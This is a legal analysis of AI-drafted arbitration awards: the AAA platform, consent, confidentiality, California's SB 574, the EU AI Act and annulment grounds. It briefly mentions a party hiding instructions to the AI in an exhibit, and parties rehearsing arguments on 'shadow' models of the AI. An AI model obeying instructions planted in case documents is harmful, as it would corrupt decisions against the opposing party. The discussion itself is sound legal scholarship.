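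ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian arbitration provider, launched its aiADR service for small disputes in August 2026. It says it familiarised the service's AI with Canadian case law, which gives the AI some legal knowledge that the parties did not supply. The AI decides on the parties' material and arguments, and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the award is issued. The AI's knowledge of case law helps a party who knows no law, but it also makes it more important to tell both sides which cases the AI has used.

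The American Arbitration Association limits its models to defined collections of text, which should help keep material from the open internet out of a draft. But these collections seem to include handbooks and past awards, so the AI isn't limited to what the parties filed.

Human arbitrators also notice points that the parties have missed, and good ones ask both sides to comment before relying on those points. An arbitrator in an AI-led case can do this through the platform, but the award is due five business days after the feedback deadline. Software could help by comparing every issue in the draft with the submissions and flagging any that neither side raised. The arbitrator would then have to drop the point or ask the parties about it.

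### An arbitrator chosen by the AI

The AI picks the human arbitrator who will review its work, and the rules do not specify how it chooses. The AAA will remove the arbitrator if either party objects, which is strong protection against personal conflicts of interest. For example, if the arbitrator used to work for the contractor, the subcontractor can object and get someone else.

The appointment method may even help smaller parties. When parties choose arbitrators, a contractor with many disputes can offer future work to the ones it likes. It can't do this on the AAA's platform, because the AI selects the arbitrator.

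Because nobody has to check the reason for an objection, the contractor can still object just to avoid an arbitrator it dislikes. A contractor that uses the service often will learn which arbitrators have ruled against it. Because awards are confidential, a subcontractor in its first case will not know which arbitrators those are or why the contractor objected.

The small panel makes this easier. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler counted fewer than ten available arbitrators in late 2025, and the AAA listed 17 a year later. If the AI chose at random from 17, a contractor with ten earlier cases would have about a 45% chance of getting an arbitrator who had decided at least one of them (1 − (16/17)^10). The arbitrator would have to disclose this, but the contractor would still know more about the arbitrator than its opponent did.

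Objecting to an arbitrator also doesn't help a party who doubts that the panel is independent of the AI, because the replacement comes from the same institution, which trains the arbitrators to review its AI. An arbitrator who came to trust the software while testing it, as Pipkin did, might be slower to suspect a mistake. That would hurt whichever side the mistake went against, but trusting the software gives an arbitrator no reason to favour contractors or subcontractors.

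A random draw would at least remove any question about why the AI had chosen a particular reviewer. The AAA could also let each party object once without giving a reason and require a convincing reason for any further objection.

### Confidential awards and new case files

Arbitration awards are generally confidential, so a Mondaq article raised the question of how the AAA came to use them for its AI. It speculated that the AAA treats internal use as exempt from confidentiality. Bates and Torres-Fowler describe the material as case files, which could be more sensitive than the awards alone. A construction file, for example, may contain a company's labour rates and profit margins.

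The AAA says it protected confidentiality when it trained the system. It can support this by keeping old files inside a closed system and removing names. But even with a closed system, the earlier parties may not have agreed to this use of their files, and people in a local building trade could recognise a dispute about the only new hospital in the county without seeing any names.

The same awards raise a separate problem for the parties in a new case. If a pattern in those awards affects the draft, neither side can read the awards and argue that its own case is different. Human arbitrators also rely on private memories of earlier disputes, but a single collection of awards can influence every draft on the platform.

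How the platform uses case files also matters to new parties. Its terms of use, the American Arbitration Association's (AAA's) *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), prohibit using case information to train the underlying foundation models. They still allow the AAA to train its own version on de-identified and aggregated operational data, "generalized insights" and voluntary feedback.

The confirmation at the end of the terms is broader. By accepting it, a party agrees that the AAA may use "your submissions" and the AI's output to help improve the platform and its AI. The party also grants the AAA and those it works with a permanent licence to modify the submissions and create new works from them, for purposes that include improving the platform. The AAA may intend the de-identification limit to apply throughout, but it should state the limit in the confirmation, which people are most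 likely to read.

### Brief reasons

The losing party in an AI-led case gets an award with "brief reasoning". The AAA can fairly call this normal for small cases. US law doesn't generally require arbitrators to explain their awards, and Bates and Torres-Fowler describe the usual documents-only award as "skeletal". Even brief reasons may therefore be more than the warehouse parties would get elsewhere.

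Reasons matter more here, though, because the parties haven't seen the analysis and have never met the arbitrator. The award is their only evidence that a person considered the case. In the award on the $48,000 claim, the arbitrator should at least identify the email, explain why it did or did not waive the requirement for written approval, and answer the losing side's best argument.

The AI has already written an analysis of each issue, so the AAA could attach the corrected versions with little extra work. But several pages of AI prose would not show what persuaded the arbitrator. Two or three sentences in the arbitrator's own words on the decisive point would be more useful, even if the AI wrote the rest.

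### What counts as consent

Supporters can answer many of these concerns by pointing out that the service is voluntary. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, chief operating officer Frank Rossi emphasises that the process is party-driven and that a case proceeds in the traditional way unless both sides opt in. How well this answers the concerns depends on what the parties knew and what choice they had.

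On the platform, a party agrees by ticking a box and clicking "Continue". The terms tell anyone who prefers the traditional process to "log out now" and give a link for filing there. They also warn that the AI's output may be wrong, incomplete or biased, and that the AAA does not monitor it in real time. These terms are clearer than most online terms, and a party accepts them when it already has a dispute and can consider whether AI suits that dispute.

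The terms are less helpful about how the AI contributes to the result. They describe its output as "informational and non-determinative", while the rules refer to a preliminary decision. The rules prevail on procedure if the two conflict, so a party that clicks to accept the terms is bound by the rules' stronger description. The terms also don't give an error rate. Daniel Guadalupe, a New Jersey lawyer quoted by Mealey's, thinks lawyers have an ethical duty to understand the technology before they consent to it. Understanding it would be hard without accuracy figures.

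An ordinary American Arbitration Association (AAA) clause does not commit anyone to AI-led arbitration. The association's *AAA Clause Drafting* includes a sample clause with "AI language", but that clause covers disputes about AI products and sends them to arbitration under the Commercial Arbitration Rules, so a company that signed it has not agreed to let an AI draft the award.

Two companies whose lawyers write AI-led arbitration into a contract have probably considered their consent carefully. They still can't know exactly what they have agreed to, because the AAA may amend the rules before anyone files a case. The respondent must also consent again after the claim arrives, which protects a company that has changed its mind but can deny the other company the quick decision it bargained for.

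A general contractor could put the same clause in a standard form that subcontractors must sign to get work. If the contractor later brings a claim, the second consent protects the subcontractor, who can withhold it and have a human arbitrator decide the case under the AAA's traditional process.

The protection is weaker when the subcontractor is owed money, as it often is. The subcontractor then has to start the case, and the rules don't make clear whether it may ignore the AI-led clause and file a traditional claim. The AAA's terms let anyone choose the traditional process, but the contractor might object that the subcontractor broke the contract by doing so. The AAA could fix this by giving claimants the same right as respondents to refuse a clause they signed before the dispute.

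Circumstances outside the rules can also pressure a party to consent. The contractor may hold back money the subcontractor has already earned, or control its next job. A small firm may accept the AI because it can't afford the traditional process. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries about a two-tier system in which valuable disputes get long human deliberation and small ones go to AI. For many small claims, however, the realistic alternative is to write off the debt, and a party may reasonably prefer an AI-drafted award. Using AI is harder to defend if the stronger party makes the choice for both.

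This will matter more if the AAA extends the service to consumers and employees. Bloomberg Government reported in February that it expects to do so eventually. Lawyers for workers already see employment arbitration as favouring employers. Asking each worker again after the dispute arises would be a useful safeguard, but only the AAA's own rules provide for it, and the AAA can change them.

Under R-4(b), the case will proceed even if the respondent files no response, but the timetable for submissions starts only if the respondent has agreed to the AI-led procedure. If the warehouse contractor never replies, the case should go to the AAA's traditional process, as long as the contract provides for AAA arbitration. A human arbitrator may still decide the case without the contractor, but the AI won't draft the award under these rules.

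That condition, which the AAA added in February, matters for notice as well as consent. The claimant supplies the respondent's contact details and the platform sends messages by email, so a notice could go to an old address or a spam folder. Under the current rules, a company that never saw the notice can't end up in an AI-led case just because it didn't respond.

Once the contractor has agreed by clicking "Continue", the arbitrator can decide on the subcontractor's papers alone if the contractor files nothing. The American Arbitration Association says the platform flags missing submissions, but the rules don't expressly tell the arbitrator to treat silence as a denial. A careful arbitrator would still make the subcontractor prove that it did the extra work and that the price was reasonable. There is also some risk that the person who clicked lacked authority to bind the company. The terms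 have users confirm that they have this authority, but an office manager dealing with an unfamiliar email may not think about it.

### Leaving after opting in

Once both parties have agreed to the procedure, neither can withdraw on its own. This is mostly fair. If one party could withdraw after reading an unfavourable summary, the other would have spent weeks on submissions for nothing, and the procedure would finish only when both expected to win. Ordinary arbitration agreements bind parties for the same reason.

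The respondent has to choose within 10 business days of the filing, before it has seen the claimant's full evidence. The contractor might expect a dispute about one email, then discover that the outcome depends on a conversation and have no clear way to ask the AAA to remove the case. A right to withdraw within a few days of the claimant's first submission would solve most of this problem, but could waste some of the claimant's work.

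The AAA can change the platform's terms of use at any time by posting new ones, and continued use counts as acceptance. These terms cover how the AAA uses a party's data. A party halfway through a case can't leave to avoid the new terms unless its opponent or the AAA agrees, and if it stops using the platform, it may miss its chance to answer. The AAA should apply the terms from the filing date to the whole case, as it already does with the rules.

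### Parties without a lawyer

The AAA's figure of nearly 40% of cases combines smaller companies with self-represented parties, so it doesn't show how many parties have no lawyer or how many use the AI-led service. Still, the group is large enough that the procedure needs to work for people who have never written a legal argument.

The procedure is probably fair to both parties in some ways. An electrician who runs a small firm doesn't have to question a witness or speak at a hearing. The platform asks for each document in turn, and the summaries put both sides' arguments into similar prose. If the electrician writes three angry pages about the project manager, the AI can extract the point that the manager ordered the work by email. An arbitrator may take that point more seriously in a clear summary than after having to search for it.

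AI can also help before the parties file anything. Linna and Linna expect it to reduce the cost of legal aid sharply. They cite a system for answering complaints in high-volume litigation that cut a junior lawyer's work from 16 hours to three or four minutes. That system served lawyers, so someone without one can't expect the same saving. But the electrician can at least ask a chatbot to organise a statement and explain what waiver means.

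Neither the chatbot nor the platform can fully replace a lawyer. The AI summarises the case a party has made, and R-6(c) limits the decision to that case. If the electrician never argues waiver, a neutral system would help one side by raising the argument, but could let a good claim fail by staying silent. An arbitrator at a hearing can bring out the point with an open question such as "What did you think the email meant?" The arbitrator in an AI-led case could send that question to both sides, but no step in the procedure prompts the arbitrator to do so.

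Parties with lawyers can also prepare for the software. Dechert suggests that they test their submissions in the Resolution Simulator, which shares the AI Arbitrator's reasoning. A contractor's lawyer could run five versions of a position statement and file the one that did best. Two Reed Smith lawyers had warned in Mealey's that parties with better tools might build "shadow" models to imitate the AI and test their arguments on them, and the AAA now offers something close to this.

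Using the simulator is legitimate, since lawyers have always rehearsed their arguments. The AAA's terms separately prohibit misleading content and attempts to get around the AI. The simulator is not the only source of advantage. Linna and Linna point out that large law firms may gain an edge from their private collections of arbitration documents.

Smaller parties may benefit more than large ones from a trial run in the simulator, because they are more likely to have missed an argument. If the electrician's trial run showed a weak result on the unsigned change order, the electrician might then look for a rule about orders given by email. The AAA could include one trial run for each side in the price of an AI-led case. This would treat both parties equally, and the party without a lawyer would no longer be the only one arguing to the AI for the first time.

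## What rules limit an arbitrator's use of AI?

An arbitrator must decide a case personally and may not hand the decision to anyone or anything else. This rule, called non-delegation, is much older than AI and is the main legal limit on AI-drafted awards. Arbitration institutions began applying it to AI in published guidance in 2024, and California put it into a statute in September 2026.

### Why an arbitrator must decide personally

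In an ordinary arbitration, the parties often choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise. Two companies arguing about a leaking roof may pick a retired roofing engineer. If the engineer gives the file to a junior colleague and signs whatever comes back, the companies get a decision from someone they didn't choose. The colleague has disclosed no conflicts of interest, and neither company has had a chance to object. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends when the arbitrator dies.

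Arbitrators may still get help, and many use assistants to organise files and draft parts of an award. Lawyers were arguing about how much an assistant may write long before language models existed. After a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, Russia complained that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the award. The Hague Court of Appeal refused in 2020 to annul the award on that ground. The court considered that arbitrators who adopt an assistant's text as their own have still made the decision.

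That reasoning helps the American Arbitration Association (AAA), whose arbitrators also adopt a text by signing it. But the Yukos arbitrators had spent years on the case and heard the witnesses, while the human arbitrator in an AI-led case may first learn about the dispute from the AI's summary.

The non-delegation rule is usually justified by the parties' choice of arbitrator. That justification also fits AI-led arbitration awkwardly, because the parties don't choose the human arbitrator. They choose a procedure in which the AI makes a preliminary decision under rule R-2(c) and a person finalises it. If the rule exists to respect the parties' choice, they are getting what they chose. If it exists to ensure that an accountable human decides every case, their consent may not be enough. Much of the disagreement about AI arbitrators is about which of these purposes the rule serves.

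### What the institutions advise

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a US non-profit that focuses on technology disputes, published its AI guidelines in April 2024, and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce followed that October, according to Faegre Drinker's *Navigating AI in International Arbitration*. The AAA issued guidance in March 2025. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) in London published its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) the same year, and the current version dates from September.

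| Guidance | Delegation | Disclosure by the arbitrator | Checking the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley, April 2024 | No part of the arbitrator's mandate | Before relying on AI material from outside the record | Don't assume a source exists if nobody can verify it |
| Stockholm, October 2024 | No delegation of decisions | Recommended when AI helps to interpret facts or apply the law | Review for quality |
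| AAA, March 2025 | AI may support judgment but not replace it | When AI materially affects the process or the reasoning | Compare with primary sources |
| Ciarb, 2025 | No giving up of decision-making powers | Parties may agree on whether and how to use AI | Verify independently |

Vienna's arbitration centre published a short note in April 2025 that also keeps decisions with the arbitrator and largely leaves disclosure to the arbitrator's discretion.

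These bodies agree that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision, but they set different limits. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Guidelines and Considerations for Arbitrators* (2024) reported that the Silicon Valley center's consultation draft barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their personal mandate" to AI. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* says that under Ciarb's guideline, arbitrators keep their decision-making powers and answer for every aspect of the award. Ciarb also advises them not to delegate tasks that could influence a decision, which is a wide restriction. In the warehouse case, the AI's list of key issues could settle the outcome by including or omitting waiver, so an arbitrator who followed Ciarb's advice strictly would have to write the list personally.

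The AAA's advice on disclosure depends on how much the AI matters to the case. If an arbitrator uses a chatbot to put 40 emails in date order, the guidance probably wouldn't call for disclosure, since the sorting shouldn't affect the arbitrator's reasoning. If the arbitrator also asks the chatbot whether the emails waived the need for written approval, the arbitrator should tell the parties.

The AAA's guidance has arbitrators keep complete control over decisions, while its AI-led rules have the AI make a preliminary one (WilmerHale, *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators*, 2026). This apparent inconsistency disappears if the guidance is for arbitrators who use an AI tool on their own initiative and the rules are for parties who have asked for one. An arbitrator in an ordinary AAA case who got a draft award from ChatGPT would not have the parties' consent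 to do so.

### What binds and what only advises

None of this guidance is law. Linklaters' *Charting the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) describes Ciarb's guideline as a non-binding "soft law" instrument. An arbitrator who ignores it may lose future appointments but breaks no legal duty, unless the parties have written the guideline into their agreement or the arbitrator has adopted it in an order. Ciarb supplies model texts for both the agreement and the order. AAA-ICDR's *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*, which sets out broader principles for arbitrators, lawyers and administrators, is also guidance.

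The AI-led rules are binding because the parties accept them by contract. Ciarb's guideline allows such contracts. A lawyer quoted in Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against “cognitive inertia”* explained that parties may agree on whether and how to use AI, subject to the applicable law. A clause reproduced in BCLP's *AI in International Arbitration* even allows the parties and the tribunal to agree in writing that using AI will reduce someone's responsibility, unless a mandatory rule prevents it. The AAA, however, holds the human arbitrator responsible for the award.

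A mandatory statute at the seat overrides the guidance and the contract. Until 2026, no US state had one aimed at arbitrators' use of AI.

### California's SB 574

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first US state statute specifically on how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI. No legislator voted against it on the floor of either chamber.

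California's SB 574 adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Under the enacted text, an arbitrator may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process to any generative artificial intelligence tool" (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Before relying on AI output that isn't in the case record, the arbitrator must make "appropriate disclosures" to both sides and, where practical, give them a chance to comment. The section preserves arbitrators' existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence.

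Generative AI means a system that can produce synthetic text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. This covers any large language model. It probably doesn't cover a simpler program that only outputs a number, such as a 70% chance that the claimant should win. But an arbitrator who followed that number without question would still breach the general rule against delegation.

The law doesn't define "delegate" or "decisionmaking process", and it sets no penalty for arbitrators. A losing party may try to cite a breach to challenge the award. According to the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), the State Bar will also handle complaints about arbitrators and firms that join its voluntary certification programme, but the programme was not yet operating in August 2026.

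Lawyers also get new duties. They may not delegate the practice of law to AI, and they must take reasonable steps to check its output. They must personally verify every citation in their court papers and tell the court when they have used AI to prepare a document. Mayer Brown points out that the filing and disclosure duties refer to courts, so it is unclear whether they extend to arbitration.

The confidentiality duty may matter more on the AAA's platform. A lawyer may enter nonpublic information into a generative AI system only if nobody can access the information except the lawyer and authorised people who have a duty to protect it. A California lawyer who uploads a client's labour rates would need to be satisfied that the AAA, its technology suppliers and the opposing company are all authorised to see the rates and have a duty to protect them.

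Section 1282.1 has no special provision for pending cases. An AI-led case takes about 12 weeks if nobody asks for more time, so one filed in November 2026 could still be pending on 1 January 2027.

### Arguments over the bill

Mayer Brown reported that state senator Tom Umberg, who wrote the bill, wanted decisions entrusted to arbitrators to be "made by people, not algorithms". Legislators were aware of the AAA's product, since committee analyses described it at length.

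The bill's supporters were Oakland Privacy, the service workers' union SEIU California and TechEquity Action. Oakland Privacy called it a set of "modest baseline standards" for problems that were becoming more frequent. Most of its argument concerned personal information in public AI systems, where it considered consent "somewhat irrelevant" because people involved in a lawsuit are under some coercion. A subcontractor that accepts AI-led arbitration because it can't afford to wait for its money could also be under some coercion.

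The AAA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), it asked for "thoughtful calibration" so that well-meant safeguards would not impede innovation. It cited its standards and guidance to arbitrators as evidence that it already took the risks seriously. According to the legislative analyses in CalMatters, the AAA also wanted clearer provisions on AI and protection from liability when an arbitrator uses AI.

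The AAA's most detailed published objection concerned the confidentiality of mediation records when someone complains about a certified mediator. Legislators narrowed that part of the bill but kept the ban on delegation without adding a definition. The AAA's complaint about clarity was fair, and the enacted text doesn't resolve it.

The final law places lighter demands on judges than on arbitrators. An earlier version would have required judges to disclose any reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling, but the final law only has the state's Judicial Council revisit its advisory standard for judges. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk built by the company Learned Hand, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

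### Does AI-led arbitration break the new law?

Suppose an arbitrator in Los Angeles handles the warehouse case on the AAA's platform in February 2027. The AI lists the issues, finds that the contractor waived written approval, accepts the $48,000 price and drafts an award. The arbitrator checks the draft against every exhibit, agrees with it and signs.

On a strict reading, the arbitrator has broken the law. The ban covers "any part" of a process, and deciding a case includes choosing the issues, weighing the evidence, applying the law and setting the amount. The AI did all of these first, and the arbitrator's later review doesn't change that. Under the AAA's own rules, the result is a preliminary decision, so it would be hard to argue that the AI played no part in deciding.

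Puri (2026), a mediator and former San Francisco judge, took this view in *AI in ADR*, expecting the bill to make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* also concluded that California-based cases could not use it. Both discussed an earlier draft of the bill, which also barred arbitrators from letting AI replace their independent analysis and from delegating tasks that could influence a decision.

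On a more lenient reading, delegating a decision means giving up authority over it. The arbitrator in Los Angeles kept that authority, because the AI's draft had no legal force and the arbitrator could have reversed it. Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) reports that Umberg told a committee a human would have to "make ultimate decisions with respect to arbitration". A legislative analysis in CalMatters describes the aim as preventing AI from making "the actual judgment in the case". An arbitrator who has tested every finding has made that judgment in the ordinary sense.

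The deleted clauses don't settle the matter. The AAA could argue that legislators chose a narrower law by removing the wording that most clearly covered its product. An opponent could reply that the deletion changed nothing, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already described the extra clauses as "various synonyms" for delegating. Legislators also deleted a clause making arbitrators responsible for the award even if they used AI "to assist with the decisionmaking process". That clause implied that some assistance was lawful, so its removal slightly weakens the AAA's case.

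The AAA could also argue from the wording of section 1282.1, which restricts what "an arbitrator" does with "their" process. In an AI-led case, the parties and the AAA's rules give the AI its role, often before the human arbitrator has read anything, so arguably the arbitrator never had that part of the process to delegate. This reading is probably too generous, because it would let any institution escape the law by writing an AI into its rules. Legislators also knew about the AAA's product when they passed the law.

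The strict reading fits the words "any part" better, while the lenient one fits the purpose Umberg described. WilmerHale treats it as unresolved whether meaningful human review can cure earlier AI involvement. A court might look at what the arbitrator did. An arbitrator who reads the contract, the timesheets and the repair invoice has a good defence, but one who relies on the AI's summaries has let it find the facts, and fact-finding is part of the decision even on a fairly lenient view.

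The legal risk would fall too if California arbitrators recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's analysis, because the AI would then be checking a human decision. The AAA would also need to drop the phrase "preliminary decision" from the rules for those cases.

The restriction on material outside the record could be a problem even if the delegation ban is not. If the AI's draft relies on a waiver case that neither party cited, the arbitrator would have to tell both sides and, if practical, let them comment. But the AAA's feedback stage comes before the draft, so the arbitrator would have to add another round of comments within a five-day deadline. Past awards are even harder to disclose, because the arbitrator may not know that one shaped the draft, and confidentiality could prevent the AAA from showing it to the parties.

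### Can the parties agree to it anyway?

Section 1282.1 has no exception for consent. The sections on either side of it, which cover the appointment of arbitrators and the conduct of hearings, apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Legislators left that exception out of the new section, which suggests they meant it to be mandatory.

California also has a general rule that people may waive a law that exists solely for their own benefit, but not one that exists for a public reason. The AAA could argue that non-delegation protects only the parties, so they can waive it. That argument would be strongest if both parties were companies that had lawyers and opted in after the dispute arose. But Umberg's wish for people, not algorithms, to decide cases sounds more like a public reason.

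In July 2026, the AAA offered California parties only advisory awards. An advisory award might avoid the problem, because California courts generally treat a binding decision as a defining feature of arbitration, but the subcontractor couldn't use it to collect its money.

The parties could also choose a seat in another state. Construction companies are less free to do this than most, because a separate California statute voids contract terms that force a California subcontractor to arbitrate out of state over work done in California. An agreement made after the dispute arose might be safer, but a court asked to enforce the award in California could still question whether the parties had moved the case only to avoid section 1282.1.

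### Could federal law override California's?

The Federal Arbitration Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable in any contract that involves interstate commerce, which includes most commercial building work. The Act overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption, so states can't treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026) considers and dismisses this risk, reasoning that the bill only guides the use of AI and doesn't affect whether parties can arbitrate their claims. That is convincing when an arbitrator uses ChatGPT without telling anyone, because no agreement calls for its use, but less convincing in an AI-led case, where the parties have agreed in writing to use the AI.

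Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the federal Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. David Horton of the UC Davis School of Law said in the same article that a categorical state ban on AI would risk preemption unless the Supreme Court found that automation is prohibited. Under the Court's precedents, a state may not interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration". The AAA could argue that choosing who or what prepares the decision is one of those attributes. California could answer that the warehouse companies can still have a quick, cheap, documents-only arbitration decided by a person.

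California's position would be stronger if the contract chose California arbitration law. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a California procedural rule to apply because the parties had agreed to California law. If the warehouse contract adopted the state's arbitration statute, the companies would have accepted section 1282.1 as part of it.

How a court reads the law also affects whether the law survives. The strict reading comes close to banning AI-led arbitration in California, which makes a federal challenge more likely. A judge who wanted to avoid a conflict with federal law could adopt the lenient reading and require thorough human review.

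### The case for letting parties choose AI alone

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the Federal Arbitration Act allows parties to choose an AI instead of a human as their arbitrator. Because arbitration is based on contract, they think what matters is whether both sides agreed to be bound by the result, not whether an AI counts as a person.

US courts have given parties a lot of freedom over procedure. Judge Richard Posner wrote in a 1994 appeal that parties could agree to almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", a panel of three monkeys. Two companies could let a coin toss settle a $5,000 invoice, and a capable AI that reads both sides' documents is a much better method. On this view, the rule against delegation doesn't stop parties from choosing an AI to decide their dispute, because no human arbitrator is delegating a decision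 to it.

The argument is persuasive in principle for two well-advised companies with a small dispute, but it is weaker as a reading of current law. The federal Act refers to arbitrators' corruption and misbehaviour, which suggests that Congress had people in mind in 1925. Bloomberg Government reported Schmitz's view that the enforceability of a purely AI-made award is "questionable" if no human signs off on it. Some countries explicitly require human arbitrators. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to serve as arbitrator in a domestic case.

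Freedom of contract is also a weaker justification for AI arbitrators when one side wrote the contract. A worker or small subcontractor who accepts an AI arbitrator in standard terms hasn't chosen it in the sense Broyde and Mei rely on. Even without arbitration law, parties can always agree to follow an AI's answer as a settlement. They turn to arbitration law so that a court will enforce the answer against a party who regrets it, and a legislature can reasonably attach conditions to that enforcement.

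### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more than arbitrators. It classes certain uses as high-risk and places duties on the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them, but it doesn't forbid AI from taking part in a decision.

One high-risk category in the EU AI Act covers AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration. The Act's preamble limits this extension to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, and says final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". A tool that analyses a contract dispute and drafts a binding award would almost certainly count as high-risk, but one that only sorts exhibits or does another narrow procedural task probably wouldn't.

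The Act can apply to AI suppliers outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems' output. An AI-led case between two Ohio companies would fall outside the Act, but one between an Ohio contractor and a German equipment supplier might be covered, especially if the contractor had to enforce the award in Germany.

The law firm Pinsent Masons said the Act's duties on arbitrators would start in August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the rules for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, through amendments the European Commission first proposed in November 2025. On that timetable, institutions that want to offer AI-drafted awards in Europe have about a year to prepare.

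Suppliers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. They must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions they give to users. An institution or arbitrator using such a system in Europe would therefore receive accuracy figures, which the AAA has not published for its own system. However, the Act doesn't clearly entitle the parties to see those figures.

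## Can a losing party have an AI-drafted award set aside?

A losing party can ask a court to set aside an AI-drafted award, but it must show a serious fault in how the arbitrator reached the decision. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated the decision to an AI tool. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

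Unlike the parties in Quebec, the parties to an AI-led case agree to an AI draft. The loser will therefore usually have to argue that the human arbitrator failed to review the draft, which is hard to prove.

### The legal grounds

Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate an award that was obtained by corruption, fraud or "undue means", or made by a corrupt or evidently partial arbitrator. A court can also vacate an award if the arbitrator refused to postpone a hearing for good reason, refused to hear important evidence, or misbehaved in another way that harmed a party's rights. The last ground covers arbitrators who exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no final and definite award.

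The US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties can't add by contract to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for setting aside an award. Two companies therefore couldn't agree to have a court check the AI's legal reasoning under the Act. The loser normally has three months to serve notice of a challenge.

A different set of grounds applies when the winner tries to collect abroad. Suppose an Ohio subcontractor wins an AI-led arbitration against a German company and wants to collect from the company's bank account in Frankfurt. More than 170 countries, including Germany, have joined the New York Convention of 1958, and Article V lists the only grounds on which their courts may refuse to enforce a foreign award. A refusal doesn't annul the award, so the subcontractor could still try to collect in another country.

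The table matches complaints about an AI-led award with the nearest ground in each text.

| Complaint | Section 10 (US) | Article V (abroad) |
|---|---|---|
| A party hid instructions to the AI in an exhibit | Fraud or undue means | Public policy |
| The human arbitrator had undisclosed ties to one side | Evident partiality | Procedure not as agreed, or public policy |
| The arbitrator ignored important evidence or relied on a point one side couldn't answer | Refusal to hear evidence, or other misbehaviour | Party unable to present its case |
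| The arbitrator left the decision to the AI | Exceeded powers | Procedure not as agreed, or public policy |
| The AI misread the contract and the arbitrator missed it | Normally none | Normally none |

Delegation to AI fits best under the "exceeded powers" ground, but US courts read that ground narrowly. Daily Jus, an arbitration news site, explains that courts step in when arbitrators stray from the role the parties gave them, not when arbitrators perform that role poorly. In *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010), the Supreme Court vacated an award because the arbitrators had applied their own view of good policy instead of interpreting the contract.

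The College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Beware of Generative AI* asks whether arbitrators who hide their use of AI have "imperfectly executed" their powers, a phrase from the same part of section 10. They probably have not, because the phrase applies to awards that leave something unresolved, and an AI can draft a definite award.

Courts seldom accept public policy as a reason to refuse enforcement. An article on Mondaq suggests it could apply if biased data led to a discriminatory award, or if AI had effectively decided a case and the enforcing country requires human arbitrators.

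### What courts decided about arbitrators' assistants

Before AI, losing parties sometimes complained that an assistant had written the award, and they nearly always failed. Russia made this complaint in the Yukos case, relying partly on an analysis of writing style. According to Mondaq, the Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the tribunal's assistant had contributed significantly to the text, but rejected the complaint because Russia hadn't shown that he took part in the decisions. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise, the tribunal could choose how much to rely on him for drafting.

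Courts in France, Germany, England, Switzerland and Belgium have rejected similar complaints. In the English case *P v Q* (2017), a party learned how the tribunal used its secretary only because the chairman accidentally sent the party's lawyers an email meant for the secretary, asking for his reaction to a letter from that party. Even with the email, the party couldn't persuade the court that the arbitrators had delegated too much.

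These cases help the winner of an AI-led award, because they separate writing the text from deciding the case. But in an AI-led case the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and few tribunals would describe an assistant's draft that way. The winner would need to convince the court that the human arbitrator made the final decision and didn't just sign the AI's draft.

### The Quebec case

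The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) began when Osman, a company that runs a care residence in Montreal, claimed about C$1,225,000 for a period when it had beds available but no residents yet. The public health authority refused to pay, and confirmed its refusal on 3 November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. Its trade association, ARIHQ, sent one on 1 August 2024.

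The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ then asked the court to annul the award for two reasons.

They first argued that the 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for bringing a contract claim. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because even an error about a mandatory law would not have been enough to annul the award. The arbitrator's result may also have been correct, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a building contractor 120 days to notify the owner of a claim.

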